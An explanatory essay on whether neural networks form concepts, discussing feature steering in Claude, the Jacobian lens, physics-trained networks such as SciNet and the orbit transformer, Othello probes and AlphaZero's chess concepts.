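Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times the highest activation they had observed. Beckmann and Queloz describe how this changed Claude's answer to a question about its physical form. Before the change, Claude said it didn't have one. With the feature turned up, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its cables.

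No ordinary input would produce such an activation, so this experiment, like many interventions, may reveal little about how the model normally works. But random damage is very unlikely to produce a fluent answer about this particular bridge, so the direction must be connected to what the model can write about the bridge.

One feature in the smallest dictionary responds to errors in computer code. It was active when a program in Python, C or Scheme contained the misspelled variable "rihgt", but not when the same misspelling occurred in English directions for a walk. It also responded to division by zero. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they fixed it at a large negative value, the model responded to a faulty program with the output the program would have produced without the fault.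 The feature therefore affects the model's predictions in a way that fits errors in code but not misspellings in general.

Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. When a function named "bar" only called another function, the feature was active if the other function added its inputs and inactive if it multiplied them. The researchers turned this feature up while the model processed a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3 instead of 2, along with an explanation that the function returns the sum. The addition feature thus combined correctly with two numbers it had no special connection to.

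Templeton and colleagues also removed features that were active at their normal strength, which avoids the problem of unnatural activations. They gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and measured how each active feature affected the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". A feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness had the largest effects. Some more active features, such as one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", had less influence, so looking only at the strongest activations would have missed part of the explanation.

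The bridge feature clearly plays two of the six concept roles. It sorts, at least when strongly active, and it causally affects the model's behavior. The experiments don't test whether the model can revise the feature, since the weights stayed fixed. They also don't show stimulus independence, because the researchers, not the model, kept the feature active when the conversation was about something else. There is some evidence of recombination for the addition feature but little for the bridge feature.

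Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the steered model misapplied a concept when it described itself as a bridge, which would show that the feature can be in error. But the researchers forced that error by steering the model. It would be more convincing if the feature became strongly active without steering for a similar bridge, such as the red suspension bridge in Lisbon, and the model then gave answers true only of the Golden Gate Bridge.

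### One San Francisco or eleven?

The number of concepts researchers find depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco. The next one had two narrower features in its place, and the largest had eleven. Larger dictionaries also contained features with no counterpart in the smaller ones, such as a group for earthquakes.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a chemical element, city, animal or food had its own feature depended mainly on how often its name occurred in the training text. From this pattern they estimated that finding a feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion active features.

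A model may have information even when the dictionary has no feature for it. As the researchers point out, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State could together identify New York City. So we can't count a model's concepts by counting dictionary entries. The model may have one state for San Francisco that the autoencoder divides into eleven, or eleven states that a smaller autoencoder merges. Steering can show that a direction affects the model's output, but not that it functions as a single unit in the model. This adds to the doubt raised by Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extract readable directions from random networks too.

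The directions are at least not just copies of single neurons. For 82 per cent of a random sample of features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer correlated with the feature at more than 0.3. Templeton and colleagues also judged randomly chosen features much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Cammarata would presumably dispute that judgement, since he finds a main meaning in most neurons, but the correlations don't depend on what anyone thinks the neurons mean.

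Features with related meanings tend to have similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, are close to the bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist areas abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The researchers also found clusters for diseases, organs and vaccines around a feature for immunology, with legal immunity at some distance. This arrangement resembles how people relate these subjects, and we would expect it if what a model learned about one subject carried over to its neighbours. But the researchers judged the resemblance by inspection and did not compare the distances with people's ratings of similarity.

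Some features don't correspond to anything people normally name. One set responds to a particular position in a list, such as the third item, whether the items are numbers, letters or first names. These features are inactive on the first line, presumably because nothing yet shows that the text consists of lists. People wrote the lists, but few of them would have discussed this property, so these features depend less on human vocabulary than a feature for a famous bridge does.

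### Concepts that researchers specify before they look

The bridge feature came from a dictionary that the researchers extracted without choosing a property in advance, whereas researchers using a probe specify the property first. Templeton and colleagues also searched for concepts they had specified, when they looked for a feature for each London borough.

Choosing which property to look for after training doesn't make a feature designed, because the search doesn't change the model, but it does affect what a successful search shows. A probe for a property can succeed even if the model does nothing special with that property, since the researcher's labels determine which direction the probe finds. A direction from a dictionary wasn't fitted to any label, so it is better evidence that something in the activations distinguishes the property. But someone still has to name the direction, and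 may choose the wrong name.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method between these two. It takes its list of possible concepts from the model's vocabulary, but nobody has to say which of them matters for a given text. They call it the Jacobian lens. For a layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

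Here h_ℓ is the vector of activations at layer ℓ, and h_final is the vector at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative gives the rate at which each final activation changes with a small change in an earlier one. "Norm" rescales the final activations, the matrix W converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations at layer ℓ tend to make the model produce, now or later.

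The lens averages each direction's effect over 1,000 texts. If there were only two texts, and a small increase along some direction raised the score for "spider" at a rate of 3 in one and 1 in the other, the lens would use 2. A direction that raises the score for "spider" only because of something peculiar to one text will have a low average. The method therefore aims to find states that the model could put into words in many situations, even if it doesn't do so in the text being examined.

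### Exchanging a spider for an ant

Because the lens is defined by its effect on words, it should be expected to predict what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether the model also uses the same states in reasoning that never appears in its output. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

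They then replaced "spider" with "ant" by swapping the activations' coordinates along the two words' directions. If the directions were at right angles and the coordinates were 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", the swap would make them 0.2 for "spider" and 3 for "ant" and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

In 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, the exchange produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. If the direction for "spider" already contains some "8", the exchange may have worked by swapping the answers rather than the hidden steps. To test this, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the hidden steps took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 per cent of its depth, as we would expect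 if the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

In another example from the paper, the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small") and answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the English words with "long" and "longer", the answer became 长, the Chinese for "long". The word "Chinese" also appeared in the lens, so the model seems to represent the meaning of the answer separately from the language it has to use.

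This is stronger evidence than the check on Wikipedia articles, because it shows that a state shared between languages helps produce the answer and doesn't just respond to the question. The paper mentions earlier work by Wendler and colleagues that also decoded English-like intermediate states from texts in other languages. But a lens that ranks vocabulary tokens has to describe every state with a token. A state that is neutral between English and Chinese might appear as "big" because the training text contains more English, so the example doesn't show that the model translates everything into English.

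### The same state in different tasks

A state that functions as a concept should be useful for more than one kind of question. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap, without any adjustment for the question, made the model give China's capital, language and continent.

The researchers repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words. Each group had four kinds of question, and each kind had 12 exchanges, making 192 trials in total. The intended answer came first in 76 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 (53 per cent) when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchanges worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail if the original word had been only weakly present in the lens.

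This is the best evidence so far for recombination, since one state for a country can combine with states for several questions about it. It falls short of Evans's generality constraint because the exchange failed in about half the trials even at double strength, and because the trials didn't test unusual combinations. Each one swapped a word for another from the same group, such as one country or month for another. Still, a change that carries over to several tasks is stronger evidence than a correct definition, because a model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

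Another experiment shows the limits of this flexibility. The model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by different tasks. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed each task.

| Task | Usual result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
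| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Detected | Detected |

The first four results changed together, as we would expect if they depended on a single state for the language. The model must also have used information about the language in the last two tasks, but in some other form. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern.

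Line length showed a similar contrast. When the model continued a text with line breaks at a regular width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

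These results complicate any claim that a model "has the concept" of Spanish or of a line's length. A model can carry the information in one form that supports a skill and in another that lets it answer new questions, and only the second form resembles a concept as Camp or Newen and Bartels understand it. Similarly, a person can speak grammatical Spanish without being able to state the rules.

A probe could easily confuse the two. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for the hidden steps without the lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied the same thing in different words. The lens directions accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance of these vectors. Yet swapping only that part produced the intended answer for 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping everything else worked for 28 per cent, and for only 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens directions for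 the hidden step at their normal values. Most of what a probe picks up about China may therefore play little part in reasoning about China.

### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues also found some evidence of stimulus independence. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the lens at several layers, although neither the instruction nor the sentence contained it. In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

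The instruction is part of the model's input, so the model is still responding to a stimulus. Its independence is closer to Alex's than to that of Camp's animals, which can think about places they can't see and decide for themselves when to do so. But the model itself activated a state unrelated to the words it was writing, whereas the bridge feature became active in unrelated conversations only when researchers forced it. The model's control was imperfect, because telling it to ignore something made that thing appear more often than giving no instruction did, as happens when people try not to think of a white bear.

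In another experiment, the researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, such as 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions. From a little more than a third of the way through the model, they were close to those for one country or the other, and switched abruptly at a threshold. The model had turned a graded input into a choice between two categories. The effect also appeared in a measurement that didn't use the lens.

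The lens has serious limits. It can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, appears as two separate words. A concept for which people have no word might not appear at all, so the lens is poorly suited to finding the most interesting undesigned concepts. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Recombination also requires more than having the right concepts active at the same time, and the lens doesn't show how the model connects them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a thought about a spider with eight legs or one about eight spiders with legs.

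As a partial test of how much depends on these states, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this across many layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments hardly changed. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. Anthropic's own summary that the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions" is therefore too sweeping.

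Most of these experiments used Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect in the same way. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues' title makes a comparison with a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences. The evidence about concepts doesn't depend on whether they do.

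### Is this understanding, or good compression?

Beckmann and Queloz think that features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge amount to a modest form of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping connections. A person who understands what the bridge is can recognise it from its name, from the phrase "the orange bridge in San Francisco" or from a photograph taken at night. If a model connects all of these to one internal state and uses it to produce suitable responses, that state does what a concept does for a person. They call this conceptual understanding, and distinguish it from knowing facts about the bridge and from grasping principles that explain many facts.

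In 2025, Tarng and colleagues described a feature for eyes. It responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes. These inputs look very different as text, so the feature is hard to explain as a response to a particular string of characters.

Beckmann and Queloz consider the deflationary reply that any system learning to predict complex data will use hidden variables, and that these will correlate with whatever produced the data if the system compresses it efficiently. On this view, finding a variable that correlates with the bridge doesn't show that the variable is about the bridge.

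The connection between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an ideal code needs

−log₂ p

bits to store that token. Suppose a text describes an orange bridge in San Francisco and is about to name it. A model that has kept no record of the description might give the right word a probability of 0.01, which costs 6.6 bits. A model with a state for "this text is about the Golden Gate Bridge" might give it a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit. Training would favour the second model whether or not that state deserved to be called a concept.

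Beckmann and Queloz answer that steering shows the feature plays a causal role in the model's behaviour, beyond mere correlation. They also appeal to the function that training could give the feature.

The causal role isn't enough to answer the objection, because the hidden variables of an ordinary compression method have causal roles too. If an analyst raises a pupil's general factor in Spearman's factor analysis, every predicted test score goes up, but few people would say that the analysis has a concept of intelligence. The exchanges of countries and languages answer the objection better, because one state contributed to different answers depending on the question. In Boge's terms, the state for "France" has at least a good claim to be a functional concept proxy relative to questions about capitals, languages and continents.

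A defender of the objection could say that reusing a state in this way proves nothing further, because it also helps to compress text. But that only concerns why the state arose. People's concepts may also have developed because they summarise experience efficiently, and they would still be concepts. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar point using John Dewey's view that the test of an idea lies in its consequences, which for a language model are better or worse predictions. The objection therefore succeeds only against those who infer a concept from a correlation without testing what the state does.

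They also don't claim that a model understands everything it writes about. Some of its answers may come from memorised text or shallow word patterns, and others from the kinds of state described here, so we have to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer. With the Spanish passages, for example, a model would look equally competent continuing a passage or naming its author's language, but exchanging one state affected only the naming.

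The compression objection still has some force as a question about what the feature represents. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write about the bridge, and if most of them wrote that it was in Oakland, predictions that agreed with them would have a lower loss. The feature's function might therefore be to track writing about the bridge rather than the bridge itself. Its response to photographs is evidence against the narrowest version of this view, that it tracks only words. But the feature might still track how people describe the bridge, because a model that learns to connect pictures with text could have learned which photographs people describe with the bridge's name.

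## Do networks trained on physics or board games form the concepts people use there?

A language model can learn a category such as *bridge* from people who have already named it. Physics and board games provide a clearer test because researchers know exactly which quantities matter, can calculate them for every input, and can train a network on data that doesn't name them. For example, a list of a pendulum's positions doesn't include its damping.

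In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain why text is a harder case. Counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so a direction for such a fact inside a language model may come straight from the data. They count a model of the world as learned only if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can read it from the network's internal state and no function of the same kind can read it from the input. The lamp network passes this test, since no weighted sum of its inputs solves the task.

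They don't accept perfect accuracy as proof either, since a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table.

### Finding particles without the physicists' variables

When protons collide in an accelerator, they sometimes produce a heavy particle that decays almost at once. Detectors record only what it decays into, so physicists calculate variables that reveal what was there before. The most important is the invariant mass. If a particle decays into B and C, its mass m is given by

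m² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

where E is energy, p is momentum, and the units make the speed of light equal to 1. Suppose B and C have negligible mass and an energy of 5 each. If they fly off in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and m is 10. If their momenta are (3, 4) and (−3, 4), the total momentum is 8 and m is √(100 − 64) = 6. The energies are the same in both cases, so m depends on how the measurements combine.

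*Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, 2014) tested whether a deep network needs variables chosen by physicists. The networks had to separate simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson from collisions that produced two top quarks. Both kinds of collision leave the same types of particle in the detector. Each network received 21 basic measurements (mostly momenta and angles), seven invariant masses that physicists had chosen, or both.

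They scored each method by the area under a curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen Higgs collision higher than a randomly chosen top-quark collision. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

| Method | Basic measurements | Hand-built variables | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
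| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Adding the hand-built variables raised the shallow network's score by 0.083 but the deep network's by only 0.005. The deep network also did better with the basic measurements alone than with the hand-built variables alone, so it must have used information that the physicists' variables left out. Widening the shallow network to 10,000 hidden units gave it roughly as many adjustable numbers as the deep one but raised its score on the basic measurements only to 0.790, so size doesn't explain the difference between the two networks.

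In a second task, which involved hypothetical supersymmetric particles, the deep network had a much smaller advantage. On the basic measurements, it scored 0.872 and the shallow network scored 0.867.

Baldi and colleagues think the deep network in the Higgs task discovered the insight contained in the hand-built variables. That is plausible, but the scores show only that it found equally useful information. The shallow network, using the hand-built variables, tended to select collisions with masses close to the expected values. The deep network selected those too, but also some with masses far from them, so if it had a state for invariant mass, it wasn't relying on that alone.

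The researchers also trained networks to calculate the seven masses from the basic measurements, and a shallow network did almost as well as a deep one, with a mean squared error of 0.089 compared with 0.081. The shallow network may therefore have done worse in the main task because it had no further layer in which to use the masses, rather than because it couldn't calculate them.

### What happens when the mass carries no information?

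In *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) approached the question by removing information from the data, a method they call data planing, after the carpenter's tool. If 200 collisions fall into one range of masses and 50 into another, each collision in the first range is weighted by 1/200 and each in the second by 1/50, so that both ranges count equally. They do this separately for the two kinds of collision. The mass then has the same flat distribution in both, so it can't help tell them apart.

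The researchers used the example of a hypothetical particle, Z′, that decays into an electron and a positron. The networks had to distinguish these decays from ordinary pairs produced by a photon, using the energies and momenta. A deep network scored 0.989. After the researchers flattened the mass distribution, a deep network scored 0.494, no better than guessing.

Boge calls this study impressive and takes it to support the view that the network had a functional concept proxy for *mass*. He describes the researchers as removing the information after training, but Chang and colleagues trained new networks on the flattened data. In this version of the example, only mass distinguishes the two kinds of collision, so once it is flattened, no method could do better than guessing. A table of remembered collisions would also fail, although it has no state for mass. The experiment shows where the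 useful information is in the data, but the network that scored 0.989 might hold that information in one unit, spread it over hundreds, or never combine it into a single quantity.

The researchers also tried a version in which the Z′ interacts differently with left- and right-handed particles, so that the angles of the electron and positron carry information too. With the mass flattened, a linear network still scored 0.627. When they also flattened a measure of the difference in angle, the deep network's score fell to 0.532. Physicists can therefore use planing to learn that one variable isn't enough and to help find the next.

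Planing can also remove more than intended. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) applied it to jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and found that flattening the jet's mass made another variable that was correlated with mass useless. As with the orange basketballs, a network might have been using that other variable.

Chang and colleagues are cautious about what their networks have learned. They open with a small network that separates red points from blue ones along a circular border. The border is circular because the data are arranged that way, and Chang and colleagues point out that the network cannot discover that the border is a circle.

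Boge expects that researchers could have found units for mass in the Z′ network, and that ablating them would have lowered its performance as much as planing did. That result would be good evidence, but Chang and colleagues didn't do the experiment.

### SciNet and the pendulum

A quantity is easier to locate in a network that has only a few units to represent it. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet with a narrow layer in the middle. The first half, the encoder, compresses observations into a few latent units. The second half, the decoder, has to answer a question using only those units.

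In one experiment, the observations were 50 positions of a swinging pendulum over five seconds, and the question was where the pendulum would be at some time in the first ten seconds. Its position is

x(t) = A·e^(−bt/2m)·cos(ωt)

where b is the damping, m is the mass, and the frequency ω depends mostly on the spring constant κ. A larger b makes the swings die away faster, and a larger κ makes them quicker. The researchers varied b and κ and kept everything else fixed. They never gave SciNet either number.

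After training, SciNet's predictions were off by less than 2 per cent of the size of the first swing. Of its three latent units, one changed almost linearly with b and hardly depended on κ, another changed almost linearly with κ and hardly depended on b, and the third stayed nearly constant. Boge writes that the units correlated "perfectly" with the two constants, which slightly overstates the result.

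This is better evidence than the particle experiments provide. The decoder gets information about the observations only through the latent units, so any information it has about the damping must come from them. The design therefore guarantees that the network uses these units, which researchers usually have to establish by ablation.

But the design also did much of the work of separating the two quantities. The decoder could have predicted the pendulum just as well if one unit had stored κ + b and another κ − b. Iten and colleagues discouraged this with a second term in the loss:

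loss = (error in the answer) + β × (departure from independent units)

The penalty compares the latent units' values with independent bell curves. It favours units that vary separately and discourages storing anything in an unnecessary unit, which is why the third one went unused. The penalty leads to κ and b in particular because the researchers varied those two independently in the training data. If stiff springs had usually come with heavy damping, SciNet might have mixed the two quantities. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume uncorrelated sampling and leave the correlated case to future work.

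The design helped even more in their best-known example. They gave SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, asked for the directions in later weeks, and allowed the latent units to change only by adding a constant each week. Angles around the Sun fit this constraint because the simulated planets moved in circles, with Earth advancing about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7. The direction of Mars from Earth does not fit it, since Mars seen from here speeds up, slows down and sometimes goes backwards. SciNet came to store combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, which looks like a rediscovery of Copernicus's system, but almost any way of satisfying the constraint has to use those angles.

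The two pendulum units are self-developed, since nobody specified damping or the spring constant as variables. The researchers specified that the answer should use few, mutually independent quantities, and the network learned during training which quantities fit. In Boge's terms, the units are functional concept proxies for *damping* and *spring constant* relative to predicting this pendulum. A physicist could also use the idea of damping to think about a door closer or a car's suspension, but the experiment gives no evidence that SciNet could.

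### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a network without the narrow layer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next positions. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

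Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that applies to much else:

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics. They reasoned that a system that had learned it should use it to generalise. So rather than look for a state inside the transformer, they gave it a little information about a new task and examined how it filled in the rest.

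First they made 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 points from different orbits with numbers. A simple formula calculated these numbers from the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and compared the copies' answers for other orbits. If the transformer relied on the Newtonian state, each copy should give nearly the same answer for two orbits in nearly the same state. The copies often gave different answers for such orbits, and often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

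In the second test, the researchers trained the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, and gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which meant that the masses no longer mattered and the answer within any one orbit depended only on the planet's position relative to the sun. The transformer still predicted the forces poorly. A very simple method, which used the forces from the two most similar known states, did well when the researchers gave it the true state, so the examples were sufficient.

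Finally, they trained the transformer on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. With the true state as input, the search found Newton's law every time. With the transformer's answers it found a different formula each time, such as

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

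In three of the five formulas, the force didn't depend on distance at all.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. The five formulas show that the transformer lacked Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that it had five other laws. A search for formulas will return something strange whenever the transformer's answers are bad, and slightly different bad answers can produce very different formulas.

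The test with masses is also open to doubt because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network that sees only positions can learn little about it. The researchers partly addressed this by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose movements do reveal their masses. They also gave it two correct answers for each orbit, so it could work out anything that stays constant. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/e^r, which correctly gets smaller with distance but is still wrong.

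A more basic limitation is that these tests show what a network readily learns next, not everything it contains. The transformer may have states for velocity or for the shape of an ellipse that further training on forces did not use. It may have learned Kepler's description of orbits but not Newton's explanation of them. Vafa and colleagues accept that their method can test only for concepts that somebody specifies beforehand. Even so, a state for the Newtonian quantities that didn't help the network calculate a force would lack most of what makes the concept useful to a physicist.

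*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which takes up this result, says the reason for the failure remained unclear. The contrast with SciNet suggests that the transformer may have failed because it could predict the next position without representing a force and had room for many partial methods, whereas SciNet had to fit everything into two or three numbers. Vafa and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, in which a network did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits after the researchers had built his laws of motion into it. Learning to predict accurately doesn't seem to be enough to lead a network to the physicists' concepts. Designers can help it get there, but the network then develops less by itself.

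### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a transformer to predict the next move in about 20 million random games of Othello. It received only the names of the squares played, with no board or rules, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal. They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when applied to the same network before training.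 Linear probes did much worse than those with a hidden layer.

The researchers then changed the network's activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour, and let the remaining layers run. The network's predicted moves now mostly fitted the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the predictions couldn't have come from memorising what usually follows a similar list of moves.

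Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found why the linear probes had failed. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained on those labels worked very well, and the researchers could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a direction to the activations. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is to move. This has the same form as the lamp task, so no linear probe could have combined a disc's owner with whose turn it was to work out whether the disc was black.

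The network's representation makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. It was clear, but it differed slightly from the usual human concept, so researchers who looked for that concept with a simple tool nearly missed it.

Later work has questioned how unified this representation is. In 2024, a group led by jylin04 reported that an Othello network works out the board using a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover some situations. This is compatible with the edits, which show how the network uses the state of a square, however it worked that state out.

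Vafa and colleagues raised a more serious doubt by applying their test to Othello networks of their own. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained copies of each network on a few examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give all those sequences the same label. It should also tend to give different boards different labels. They scored the networks on each of these from 0 (no better than chance) to 1.

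| Network | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Recurrent network, no earlier training | 0.228 | 0.990 |
| Recurrent network trained on Othello | 0.632 | 0.797 |

Learning to play made the recurrent network much better at treating the same board the same way. It gave the transformer no advantage on that measure and made it worse at telling boards apart. The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one.

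This test used only 210 openings of ten moves each, so it covers a small part of the game. But we should expect this pattern if training rewards a network only for predicting moves, because keeping track of a difference between two boards often doesn't improve the predictions when that difference doesn't affect the next move.

The edits show that the original Othello network uses its state for a square when it chooses a move, in a way that fits the rules and extends to impossible boards. The relabelling test shows that similar networks don't rely much on the board when they have to learn something else about it. One task that Vafa and colleagues tried was to tell who has more discs along the edge, which someone who understands Othello can see at a glance. The network's state for a square is a good functional concept proxy for *my disc* relative to finding legal moves, but its usefulness beyond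 that is limited.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and by playing against itself. It saw no human games, so if it developed human chess concepts, it can't have copied them from people.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They took many of their definitions from Stockfish, a chess program with hand-written variables such as king safety and piece mobility. The researchers trained simple probes to predict these values from AlphaZero's activations at different layers and stages of training. Many of the concepts became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved. They also modelled AlphaZero's evaluation of positions in terms of human concepts. Early in training, the evaluation depended mostly on how many pieces each side had,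 and subtler considerations such as king safety became important later.

These handcrafted variables appear in a network that was never given them. The usual caution about probes applies, and some of the variables are easy to calculate from the position. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a variable would count as learned only if a simple probe could read it from the later layers but not from the input.

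Lisa Schut and colleagues then searched for concepts that people didn't have, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives, and kept those that were teachable and new. They tested whether a direction was teachable by giving a weaker version of AlphaZero some positions where the direction mattered, and checking whether its choices improved in other such positions. They tested whether the direction was new by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could account for it.

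Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried a new set of positions. All four did better than on the first set. Four players are a small sample, and practice may explain some of the gain. But a few examples of ordinary chess tactics would probably not have taught such strong players much.

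### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on features that fail to generalise. Boge uses the term "Actually Smart Hans problem" for the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it responds to something real that people have no concept for.

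If a network develops proxies for properties that people find hard or impossible to recognise, but that hold throughout a large and complicated body of data and are very useful for prediction, scientists could predict a phenomenon without having the concepts to understand why the predictions work. Boge thinks this gap in understanding is worse if the network has only proxies. A system with real concepts might be able to explain its predictions, whereas one with proxies may give reasons that sound like nonsense even when it has found something valuable.

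Boge's leading example of success is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, it was as accurate as laboratory experiments in two thirds of the test cases. He quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online game about folding proteins, who observed that AlphaFold2 hadn't directly increased our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

SciNet shows how the problem could arise even with a network that is easy to inspect. Iten and colleagues recognised the damping unit by plotting its activation against the damping, which they already knew mattered. With an unfamiliar system, they wouldn't have known what to plot the activation against, but they would still have learned how many quantities to look for. When SciNet had to predict measurements on simple quantum systems, its errors stopped falling once it had two latent units for one system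 and six for another, the numbers that quantum theory requires.

The orbit experiment points to a different difficulty for Boge. It suggests that a network can reach an R² of 0.9999 without having learned whatever governs the orbits. When a network succeeds and nobody can say how, it may have found a property for which people lack a concept, or it may be using a patchwork of methods with no single property behind them. To establish the problem, researchers therefore need both success that people can't explain and evidence that a single property underlies it.

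The chess work provides some evidence. If studying a few positions helps a weaker network choose better moves in others, the positions probably share something that isn't an artefact of how the researchers selected them. AlphaZero seems to have met Boge's conditions at least in part before the grandmasters saw those positions. It was already stronger than any human player, and some of its strength came from patterns that people hadn't identified.

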